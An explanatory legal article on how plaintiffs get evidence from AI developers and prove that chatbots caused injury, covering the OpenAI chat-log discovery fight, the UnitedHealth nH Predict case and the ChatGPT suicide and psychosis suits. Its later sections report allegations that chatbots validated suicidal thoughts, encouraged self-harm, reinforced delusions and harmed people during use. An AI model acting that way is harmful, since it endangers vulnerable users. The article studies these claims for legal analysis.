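Arbitration clauses in consumer and employment contracts often make the company pay most of the fees, which costs little if only a few people file. Plaintiffs' lawyers have turned these clauses against the companies that wrote them through mass arbitration, in which they recruit thousands of people with similar complaints and file an individual claim for each. DoorDash, the food delivery company, faced 6,250 claims from couriers, with fees of $1,900 each, or almost $12 million before any hearing. It refused to pay, and in 2020 a federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 of the couriers, as its contract required.

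Similarly, more than 75,000 customers filed claims against Amazon over its Alexa voice assistant's recordings of their conversations, and the company dropped its arbitration clause in 2021. On 14 August 2026 it brought one back, with a class waiver and rules for handling mass claims in batches, according to PPC Land. Customers accept the new terms by continuing to use the service.

Batching takes away much of the pressure. If 1,000 people file claims and the terms allow only 50 to proceed at a time, with each batch taking six months, the last group will wait almost ten years for a hearing. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court refused to enforce rules chosen by the ticket seller Live Nation, partly because the results of a few test cases would have governed everyone else's claims. Arbitration providers have also been sued. Bloomberg Law's *US Arbitration Organization Must Contend With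 Antitrust Suit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge in Arizona let a proposed class action proceed against the American Arbitration Association over an alleged monopoly in consumer arbitration.

Mass arbitration works well for complaints like Kahn's, in which thousands of subscribers have the same grievance and can prove it with a receipt and a screenshot. It is much less useful when the evidence is inside the model, because each claimant would have to persuade a separate arbitrator to order the developer to hand over its test results, and would usually have to keep them confidential.

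## Obtaining evidence from the developer

An arbitrator usually allows much less discovery than a court, so plaintiffs with a case against a secretive company have good reason to stay in court. There they can demand documents and data, send written questions that the company must answer, and question its staff under oath before trial in depositions. They can also require the company to choose and properly prepare someone to testify on its behalf about a particular subject. New EU liability rules will also let injured people ask for some disclosure.

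### What a plaintiff can demand

In a case about an insurer's algorithm, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) quotes the federal rule on discovery, which limits it to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". To decide what is proportional, a judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the likely benefit justifies the burden. The access factor helps almost everyone who sues an AI developer, because the developer has nearly all the information. The money at stake works against people with small claims. A judge might let parents suing over a child's death search thousands of internal messages, but refuse the same search in a dispute over a $30 subscription.

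A company can't withhold evidence merely because it contains trade secrets. Instead, the company asks the court for a protective order, which limits who can see the material and what they can use it for. The most sensitive documents often go only to the plaintiff's outside lawyers and approved experts, so the plaintiff may never see the evidence her case depends on.

Legal privilege protects confidential legal advice, and a related rule protects most material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. A developer can't hide a fact by telling it to a lawyer. But if its lawyers commission a safety test to prepare for litigation, the plaintiff may not get the results.

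### Safety tests and internal messages

National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs suing over psychological harm from ChatGPT will ask for safety evaluations, messages about product plans, and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These records can show what the company knew, when it knew it, and how it responded.

Suppose a developer's tests found that its chatbot encouraged self-harm in 4 per cent of long conversations, and a manager rejected an engineer's proposed two-week fix in order to meet a launch date. A jury could find the developer careless without knowing how the model produced its words. Because negligence depends on how careful the company was, evidence about its conduct often matters more than evidence from inside the model. Evidence of conduct can also support punitive damages, which usually require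 something worse than carelessness.

The two sides negotiate which employees' files the company will search for these records and which search terms it will use. In the Minnesota case, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes using 22 sets of search terms on the files of 16 people. These searches returned more than 50,000 documents, or 37,749 after the company removed duplicates and combined email threads. By February 2026, the company had handed over about 5,500 documents from all its searches.

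Plaintiffs can miss important records if they don't know a company's internal terms. OpenAI called its work on stopping models from repeating copyrighted text "Project Giraffe". Newspapers suing the company came across the name in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email.

Companies object that requests for internal messages are too broad, or that jokes between colleagues will look bad out of context. An embarrassing message helps plaintiffs only if it proves something the law requires them to show. In a copyright case against Meta, authors obtained a message in which an engineer wrote that downloading pirated files on a company laptop didn't "feel right", but Meta still won the main ruling on training in June 2025.

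Developers might respond to this danger by testing less or writing less down, but a jury can also find a company negligent for failing to test.

### Training data

In a copyright case, training data can prove that the developer copied a particular book or article. In a discrimination case, it might show that a hiring model was trained on data from a company that had rarely employed anyone over 50. The datasets can be too large to send to plaintiffs, who may have to inspect them on the developer's equipment. Developers object that their choice of data is a trade secret and that searching the data takes a lot of work.

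*The New York Times* and other publishers had these difficulties when they sued OpenAI. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to search its training data. The court ordered a "sandbox", a closely controlled set-up in which the publishers' experts searched the data on OpenAI's laptops in one room in San Francisco. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. That November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the experts' virtual machines. OpenAI blamed a change that the publishers had asked it to make to the machine.

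A plaintiff may not need to study a developer's data if there are records of how the company got it. In the class action that authors brought against Anthropic, discovery showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The judge refused to treat this pirated library as fair use, so the downloads mattered more to the case than what the model had learned.

### Source code and model weights

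Lawyers already know how to inspect source code, the instructions that programmers write. After a Toyota sped out of control in Oklahoma and killed a passenger, the plaintiffs' experts spent well over a year examining the company's code in a guarded room without internet access. One of them told the jury that a software fault could have opened the throttle, and in 2013 the jury found Toyota liable.

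An AI product also contains ordinary code, some of which might show the score below which a hiring tool rejects applicants, or what a chatbot app does when a user mentions suicide. Developers usually argue that their code is a valuable secret and irrelevant to the claim. Courts can protect the code's secrecy by allowing inspection on an offline computer and limiting how many pages the expert can print.

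Most of a language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. An expert can learn very little by looking at these numbers, so she needs to run the model. She can then repeat the plaintiff's prompts, count how often the model gives a dangerous answer, and see whether an extra safeguard would have prevented it. She can also look for text that the model has memorised. In 2025 a team led by A. Feder Cooper showed that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. The team didn't need a court order because Meta had published the weights.

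The developer of a closed model will object that anyone who copies the weights has stolen the product. As a sensible compromise, the developer could keep a frozen copy of the model on its own servers and let the experts send it prompts. The developer should also record the model's settings and the hidden instructions that came with each conversation, since the same weights can behave differently without them.

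### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A user can usually save her own chats, but only the developer can produce other users' chats, which might show how common a fault was and whether the company had earlier warnings. Those other users have nothing to do with the lawsuit, however, and may have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else. The publishers' case against OpenAI has become the main test of how courts weigh the need for this evidence against users' privacy.

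The publishers suing OpenAI wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had deleted. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* notes that she refused within days to narrow the order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the publishers' request inappropriate. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that autumn.

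The publishers asked for a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that 99.99 per cent of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant conversations.

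In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She thought that even chats without any of the publishers' work could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Those chats also help show how common copying is, since 2,000 copied articles would be one per 10,000 conversations in a sample of 20 million, but one per ten in a sample of 20,000. And if OpenAI alone chose the relevant chats, the publishers would have to rely on its search to find lightly reworded articles.

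OpenAI (2025) objected in a letter to the judge that no court had ruled on this kind of wholesale production. Anthropic had produced five million prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance in a similar case brought by music publishers, but OpenAI pointed out that Anthropic had offered to do so. The News Plaintiffs (2025), the newspapers and other publishers filing jointly, called OpenAI's concern for privacy a pretext.

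According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), Wang relied on three safeguards for users: she had cut the number of chats from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would restrict how the publishers could use the chats. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but he thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' interests against the value of the evidence.

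Removing names does not always make people anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search records under numbers instead of names, and reporters from *The New York Times* identified one user from her searches. Long conversations with a chatbot could reveal much more. The protective order is therefore the more important safeguard, because it makes misuse of the chats punishable.

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, an average of over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering factual evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copied text, along with parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid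 for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The dispute then turned to whether OpenAI had told the truth about what it could search. Wang found that the employee OpenAI chose to testify was poorly prepared and ordered a second deposition, which took place in April. In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish the company. They allege that OpenAI had built tools to search chats for their articles and had already removed identifying details from 78 million conversations by June 2023, yet told the court that such work would be slow and expensive. They also accuse it of deleting billions of chats after they sued and of replacing about a tenth of the agreed sample with other conversations. They want the court to stop OpenAI from using the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT copied their work systematically.

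OpenAI denies misconduct. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI had also told the publishers in May that the 78 million chats had been available for inspection for more than a year. The publishers replied that nobody had told them this while OpenAI was fighting their demands for the same data.

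By early November the two sides were waiting for a ruling on whether the case needed a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers had won nearly every major ruling about the logs, but this had taken more than two years, and the public still doesn't know how often ChatGPT copied their articles. A plaintiff with fewer lawyers might have accepted OpenAI's first answer.

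### The algorithm in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family alleges that UnitedHealth, his insurer, stopped paying for his nursing home too soon, and that they had to pay for his care until he died the following year. They and others sued in November 2023, claiming that the insurer let a program called nH Predict decide when to end patients' care. The program uses earlier patients' records to estimate, among other things, how long someone will need to stay in a nursing facility.

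UnitedHealth replies that only doctors refuse coverage, and that they don't rely on nH Predict when they do. Its other clinical staff use the tool's estimates to plan patients' discharge and schedule reviews.

Most of the claims failed under federal Medicare law. The main surviving claim is that UnitedHealth broke its contract, because its policy documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. UnitedHealth asked to begin with discovery on whether the program had replaced doctors in the eight named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025), partly because the same documents would often be relevant to both the named plaintiffs' claims and the proposed class.

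In March 2026 she decided what the company had to hand over.

| Request | Ruling |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Granted |
| Names of the people who developed it | Granted |
| The internal AI review board's records on nH Predict | Granted |
| Expected savings on this kind of care from buying the company that ran the program | Granted |
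| Pay, evaluation and discipline of care coordinators | Granted |
| Government investigations of AI in this kind of care | Granted |
| Source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind the program | Refused |
| The companies' overall revenue and profits | Refused |

Elkins also limited the burden by using a sample. Thousands of employees had been involved in ending coverage, so UnitedHealth had to identify only those who worked on the cases of 300 class members.

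The refusal to order the source code makes sense for this claim. If doctors approved the program's estimates without thinking, UnitedHealth broke its promise even if the estimates were excellent. The records on staff may be more useful. The plaintiffs allege that employees risked discipline if they departed from the estimates, and a manager's warning to a nurse would be stronger evidence of that than the source code. An expert would need the data, however, to test a claim that the program underestimated the needs of disabled patients. A plaintiff's choice of legal claim can therefore determine how much evidence about an algorithm she can obtain.

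The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply. The company asked for another month, citing the volume of data and records going back almost nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. In September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) also extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, almost three years after the suit began.

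### What a court order cannot reveal

The orders against OpenAI and UnitedHealth dealt with secrecy, which a judge can overcome by making a company open its files. But she can't order it to explain something that nobody understands. In *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation* (2022), Henry Fraser, Rhyle Simcock and Aaron Snoswell warned that the opacity of AI systems would hinder injury claims of every kind. They recommended that experts fit their explanations to the facts each claim requires, instead of trying to explain the whole system.

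In an Australian case against Trivago, a hotel comparison site that advertised itself as a way to find cheap rooms, computer scientists analysed the site's ranking algorithm for both sides. The court found that the algorithm gave great weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click, and that in about two thirds of listings the most prominent offer was not the cheapest. These findings were enough to show that the advertising was misleading, without anyone having to explain why the algorithm had ranked a particular hotel as it did.

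A language model is much harder to analyse than a hotel ranking. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, announced that it was moving away from trying to explain them completely. Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But it does not consider them reliable enough to be its main protection against misbehaviour.

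If a monitor reported that a chatbot was manipulating a teenager and the company ignored the report, plaintiffs could use the report as evidence of what the company knew, even if the monitor was sometimes wrong. It would be much harder to use the monitor to prove why the chatbot wrote a particular sentence.

Many cases don't require proof of how a developer's model works. Yu and Hutson found that about 40 per cent of the federal opinions whose technology they classified described the AI only in general terms. Some of those cases had ended before discovery, but judges can often decide whether a company broke a promise or copied a book without that proof.

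### Old models and changing answers

By the time an expert gets access, the model that caused the harm may no longer be in use. Several families who are suing OpenAI blame GPT-4o, which the company removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Testing its successor would show little about what GPT-4o did in 2025. A company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so a plaintiff's lawyer should write early and ask it to preserve the weights, settings, hidden instructions and safety filters. If the company loses electronic evidence it should have kept, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage to the plaintiff's case, but can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive the plaintiff of it. Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company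 exists, but few developers have made such a commitment.

Even with the right model, the expert may get a harmless reply to a prompt that once produced dangerous advice, because chatbots usually choose each word partly at random. She can repeat the test to measure how often the dangerous advice appears. If it appears in 30 of 1,000 attempts, she can estimate that the model gives it about 3 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. That is useful evidence of a defect, and the plaintiff's chat log shows which answer the plaintiff received.

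The developer will argue that the plaintiff's test of its system was unrealistic, as OpenAI did about the examples of copied articles in *The New York Times*'s complaint. In March 2026 OpenAI asked for the prompts behind those examples and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Plaintiffs who test a system before they sue should therefore record every attempt, including the failures.

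### Getting expert evidence admitted

A plaintiff who has found an expert and given her access must still persuade the judge to let the jury hear her. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that she has enough facts or data, that her methods are reliable, and that her opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the party calling the expert to show that each requirement is more likely than not met. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

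Repeated testing of a chatbot should meet these standards fairly easily, because another expert can run the same prompts and check the result. An explanation based on the model's internal activity is easier to challenge, because the developer's lawyers would ask for the error rate of the tool that produced it and could quote the doubts of the researchers who built the tool. Plaintiffs may do better with an expert on safety engineering who can compare the company's testing with what careful developers do.

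Experts also use AI themselves, which can lead to errors. In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, an Anthropic data scientist's statement about how many chats to sample cited an article with the wrong title and authors. Anthropic's lawyers said Claude had introduced the mistake while formatting the citation. The judge struck out the paragraph containing the citation in May 2025.

### The cost to plaintiffs

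Discovery is expensive for both sides. OpenAI told the court in August 2026 that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery in the publishers' case. *The New York Times* reported spending $10.8 million in 2024 on its AI litigation as a whole. The publishers count at least 14 motions and 11 hearings in the part of the dispute that led to their request for sanctions.

In American courts, each side normally pays its own costs, win or lose. An expert who charges $600 an hour and works for 200 hours costs $120,000, and a complicated case needs several experts. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) argues that such costs often rule out individual claims. Families can share some of these costs without forming a class. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) approved the coordination of 12 injury cases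 against OpenAI, so that one judge could manage discovery for all of them. The request for coordination predicted "terabytes" of data. But the order stopped the plaintiffs from filing discovery motions until that judge was in place. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who had sued months before most of the others, had opposed coordination.

Plaintiffs must disclose evidence too. Someone who blames a chatbot for her illness will usually have to hand over medical records, and the developer may ask for her messages to friends to look for another cause. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had asked the Raine family for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this deliberate harassment. A company defending such a case has a legitimate reason to look for people who knew about a teenager's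 troubles. But a judge can limit such a request only after the company has made it, and a family that expects one may decide not to sue.

### Evidence that stays secret

What plaintiffs learn in discovery may remain secret even if it concerns public safety. Protective orders generally forbid them to use confidential documents outside the case and often require them to return or destroy the documents when it ends. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the deposition central to the publishers' complaint against OpenAI as "largely redacted" in the public court files. The Character.AI case settled before trial, where the companies' internal documents could have become public.

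Judges can refuse to keep documents secret once the parties rely on them in court. In January 2025 the judge in the authors' case against Meta rejected the company's request to black out parts of its internal discussions about pirated books, because he thought it was trying to avoid bad publicity. Regulators have the power to demand the same documents, but they first have to know there is something to ask for.

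Goodyear's G159 tyre shows how long it can take for a company's test results to become public. Lawyers for a family hurt when their motorhome crashed in 2003 repeatedly asked for Goodyear's tests of the tyre. The family settled in 2010 without having received tests showing that the tyre ran unusually hot at motorway speeds. Their lawyer later learned about those tests from a newspaper article on another case. Goodyear had settled many other claims confidentially. The federal road safety regulator did not open an investigation until the end of 2017, and Goodyear recalled the tyres in 2022.

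## Proving that the AI system caused the injury

A company's own records can show that it knew a product was dangerous, but a plaintiff still has to prove that the danger caused her injury. For example, a safety test in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm does not prove that the chatbot caused a particular child's death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law school, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims over chatbots will depend largely on causation and the facts of each case.

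### What counts as a cause

Most courts start by asking whether the injury would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. If not, the defendant's conduct was a but-for cause. Suppose a doctor gave penicillin to an allergic patient without opening the AI-written summary, which left the allergy out. A summary that listed the allergy would not have prevented the injury, so the software firm's mistake did not cause it, however careless the mistake was. The plaintiff has to persuade the jury that her version is more likely than not to be true, which lawyers usually treat as a probability above 50 per cent.

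The but-for test produces a strange result when two causes were each sufficient. If two carelessly lit fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause. Courts avoid this result by asking whether each fire was a substantial factor in the loss. California, where most of the suits over ChatGPT are pending, uses substantial factor as its general test. Its standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, unless the contribution was remote or trivial. Except in cases like the two fires, however, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so OpenAI can still win by persuading a jury that a user would have died anyway.

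Proximate cause limits a defendant's responsibility, generally to harms that were a foreseeable result of its conduct. Suppose a chatbot designed to keep people talking keeps a man up until 3 a.m., he leaves for work an hour late, and a roof tile falls on him. He would not have been there without the chatbot, but its developer would not have to pay, because falling tiles are not among the dangers that make such a design careless. California's Supreme Court rejected the phrase "proximate cause" in jury instructions in 1991 because it could lead jurors to look for the cause nearest in time or place. In a suicide case, a juror who made that mistake would always blame the person's last act, regardless of what had happened in the months before.

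### From a rise in risk to one person's injury

A plaintiff has to show general causation, meaning that the product can cause this kind of injury, and specific causation, meaning that it caused hers. General causation is sometimes easy to show. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. Doctors know that coming off anti-seizure drugs can cause fatal seizures. They know much less about whether conversations with a chatbot can make someone delusional or suicidal, and both sides in a case about such harm will need experts on that question.

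The death of a ChatGPT user proves little by itself, because there are so many users. ChatGPT has 67.7 million weekly users in the United States, according to an OpenAI figure quoted in the request for coordination that the San Francisco Superior Court granted in February 2026. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 9,500 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

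To isolate a product's effect, researchers compare people who used it with similar people who did not. They divide the risk with exposure by the risk without it, which gives the relative risk, or RR. The probability that the product caused an exposed person's injury is then:

(RR − 1) / RR

In an invented example, ten out of 100,000 people who don't use a chatbot die by suicide in a year, compared with 15 out of 100,000 similar people who use one. The risk is 50 per cent higher for users, so RR is 1.5 and the formula gives 0.5 / 1.5, or one in three. Ten of the 15 users would have died anyway. If nothing else distinguishes the 15, each family can show only a one in three chance that the chatbot caused its loss, so all 15 fail the "more likely than not" test. The risk would have to more than double before any family could win on such figures alone.

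| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 50 per cent |
| 3 | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 80 per cent |

Some courts have applied this reasoning strictly. When *Daubert* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges required evidence that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The families suing over it lost because they had none. Other courts accept a smaller rise in risk if, combined with evidence about the individual, it shows that the product probably caused the injury.

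The formula works only if the two groups are alike apart from their use of the chatbot, which would be hard to arrange. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already in distress. Heavy users could therefore have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbot did nothing to raise it. A randomised trial would solve this problem, but nobody could ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might encourage suicide.

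The formula also uses the group's average risk in place of the plaintiff's own. A man who spent hundreds of hours talking to a chatbot may have faced a far higher risk than the typical user, so a study of typical users could underestimate the probability that the chatbot caused his injury.

The true probability can also be higher than the formula suggests for other reasons. A chatbot may prevent some deaths, for instance by persuading people to call a crisis line. If, with the same invented totals, it saved four of the ten people who would otherwise have died and caused nine other deaths, there would still be 15 deaths and an RR of 1.5, but the chatbot would have caused nine of the 15, or 60 per cent. A chatbot might also hasten a death that would have come later in the same year. The law counts that as causing the death, but the annual figures would not change. The epidemiologists Sander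 Greenland and James Robins described this problem of timing in 1988. A court that rejects every claim with an RR below 2 will therefore turn away some people whose injuries the product probably caused.

Because of these difficulties, much will depend on evidence about the individual. Psychiatrists can conduct a "psychological autopsy", using medical records and interviews with relatives and friends to reconstruct a person's state of mind before death. They look for other explanations, such as an earlier illness or a recent loss, and judge whether the chatbot also contributed. This method relies heavily on judgement, so each side will probably find an expert who disagrees with the other's.

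### The claims against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT went from helping with homework to acting as a "suicide coach". According to Courthouse News, they argue that it was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever he expressed, including his most self-destructive thoughts. They also propose blocking conversations about self-harm in the same way that OpenAI can make ChatGPT refuse requests for copyrighted material. The complaint alleges that OpenAI chose not to do this, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports.

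OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it that his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI also blamed misuse, as its terms prohibited anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited all users from bypassing its safeguards.

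The referrals are strong evidence against the parents' argument that a warning on the screen would have saved Adam. If he ignored more than 100 suggestions to get help, a jury may doubt that he would have followed one more. Some American states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, but California's courts have generally declined to do so. The referrals are much weaker evidence against a claim that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations or alerted his parents, since neither measure required him to follow advice. They may even help the family, because ChatGPT would not have suggested a crisis line 100 times without detecting some sign of danger.

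The Raines' lawyers have also promised to prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market, as Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. To win on that point, they will need to connect the rush to Adam's death. If OpenAI would have released the same model after more months of testing, the rush did not cause his death.

His case is now part of the coordinated California proceeding, No. 5431, which began with 12 suits. The eight in the original request all concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. Five are about deaths, and in the other three the users survived and blame ChatGPT for delusional disorders. In every case, the plaintiffs allege that the harm came from the same features, including a memory that stored personal details, a human-like manner and a tendency to agree with the user. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT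 Product Liability Cases*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that published the request, notes that the request is naturally a partisan account.

Coordination helps most with general causation, because the families can share experts on what GPT-4o could do to its users. According to the request, lawyers will depose at least 15 experts. Each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative, so the families of a 17-year-old boy and a 48-year-old man who died cannot use the same expert report to explain both deaths.

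The proceeding has grown quickly but produced no decision on causation. In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge, Ethan Schulman, that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last years. In August Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By 1 December there were 33 suits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

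Four more private plaintiffs sued OpenAI for injuries on 14 October 2026, the same day as eight state attorneys general. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) names them as James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habibs, describes Mathias as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness and says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. The family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

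If that account is right, OpenAI cannot point to an earlier illness, as it does in the Raine case. But the lack of a known illness is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a 2018 study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that 54 per cent of people who died by suicide in 27 states had no known mental health condition. The Habibs may also need separate evidence about the model, because OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, before Mathias first expressed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in late March.

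Hill and Works say that ChatGPT caused them to suffer psychosis, from which they are now recovering. As survivors, they can testify about what they believed and why, and doctors can examine them. If their symptoms faded soon after they stopped using ChatGPT, that would support their claims, although psychosis can also subside with treatment, whatever its cause.

None of the coordinated cases had produced a jury verdict by the start of December. The nearest comparison is *K.G.M. v. Meta*. As SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, a California jury decided in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users. Meta had blamed difficulties in the plaintiff's life that began before she used social media. The verdict suggests that jurors can accept a product's design as a substantial factor in a mental illness with several possible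 causes. But K.G.M. could testify about her own experience.

### When the last act was the user's own

Defendants often argue that somebody else's later act broke the chain of causation between their conduct and the injury. Lawyers call such an act an intervening act, and a superseding cause if it relieves the defendant of liability. American courts long treated suicide as a superseding cause. In 1881 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim against a railway over a passenger who was badly hurt in a collision and took his own life eight months later, holding that his own act was the proximate cause of his death.

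Courts have since made exceptions. A hospital that treats someone for suicidal thoughts can be liable for failing to protect them, because it took on responsibility for that danger. In California, a 1960 appeals court decision, *Tate v. Canonica*, lets a family recover damages if the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse to commit suicide. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the family need only show that the distress was a substantial factor in the death.

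These rules may explain some of the wording in the cases against OpenAI. The request for coordination attributes all five deaths partly to "AI-related delusional disorder", which would fit the exception for an irresistible impulse. Four of the complaints also allege a breach of the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Breaking a safety statute can establish negligence without other proof of carelessness, but the plaintiffs must still prove causation. Showing that anyone at OpenAI acted deliberately will not be easy either, since the encouragement came from a model.

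OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. The families have a good answer because they allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide as well as failing to prevent it, and courts are more willing to hold people responsible for making a danger worse than for failing to remove it.

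A better precedent for them is *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to listeners who could find a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station argued that the teenagers' recklessness was to blame, but the same court upheld the verdict against it because the contest made reckless driving foreseeable. A family could argue that a chatbot that validates everything a suicidal teenager writes creates a similarly foreseeable danger.

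The argument about misuse also depends on foreseeability. Under California product liability law, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company should not have expected it. A developer with hundreds of millions of users should expect that some are under 18 or ignore the terms of service. But a jury can still assign part of the fault to the user and reduce the damages. If it values a family's loss at $5 million and assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the user, the family receives $3 million.

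An earlier illness does not excuse the defendant either. A careless driver who hits someone with brittle bones must pay for the fractures, even if a stronger person would not have been hurt. In July 2026 a Californian with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. If he can prove that ChatGPT made his illness worse, OpenAI would owe him damages for the deterioration but not for the illness he already had. Separating the two will be difficult, because bipolar disorder can also worsen for other reasons.

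### When the user harms someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that people close to him were trying to kill him. First County Bank, representing his mother's estate, sued OpenAI in California state court. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court a few weeks later, in *Lyons v. OpenAI*.

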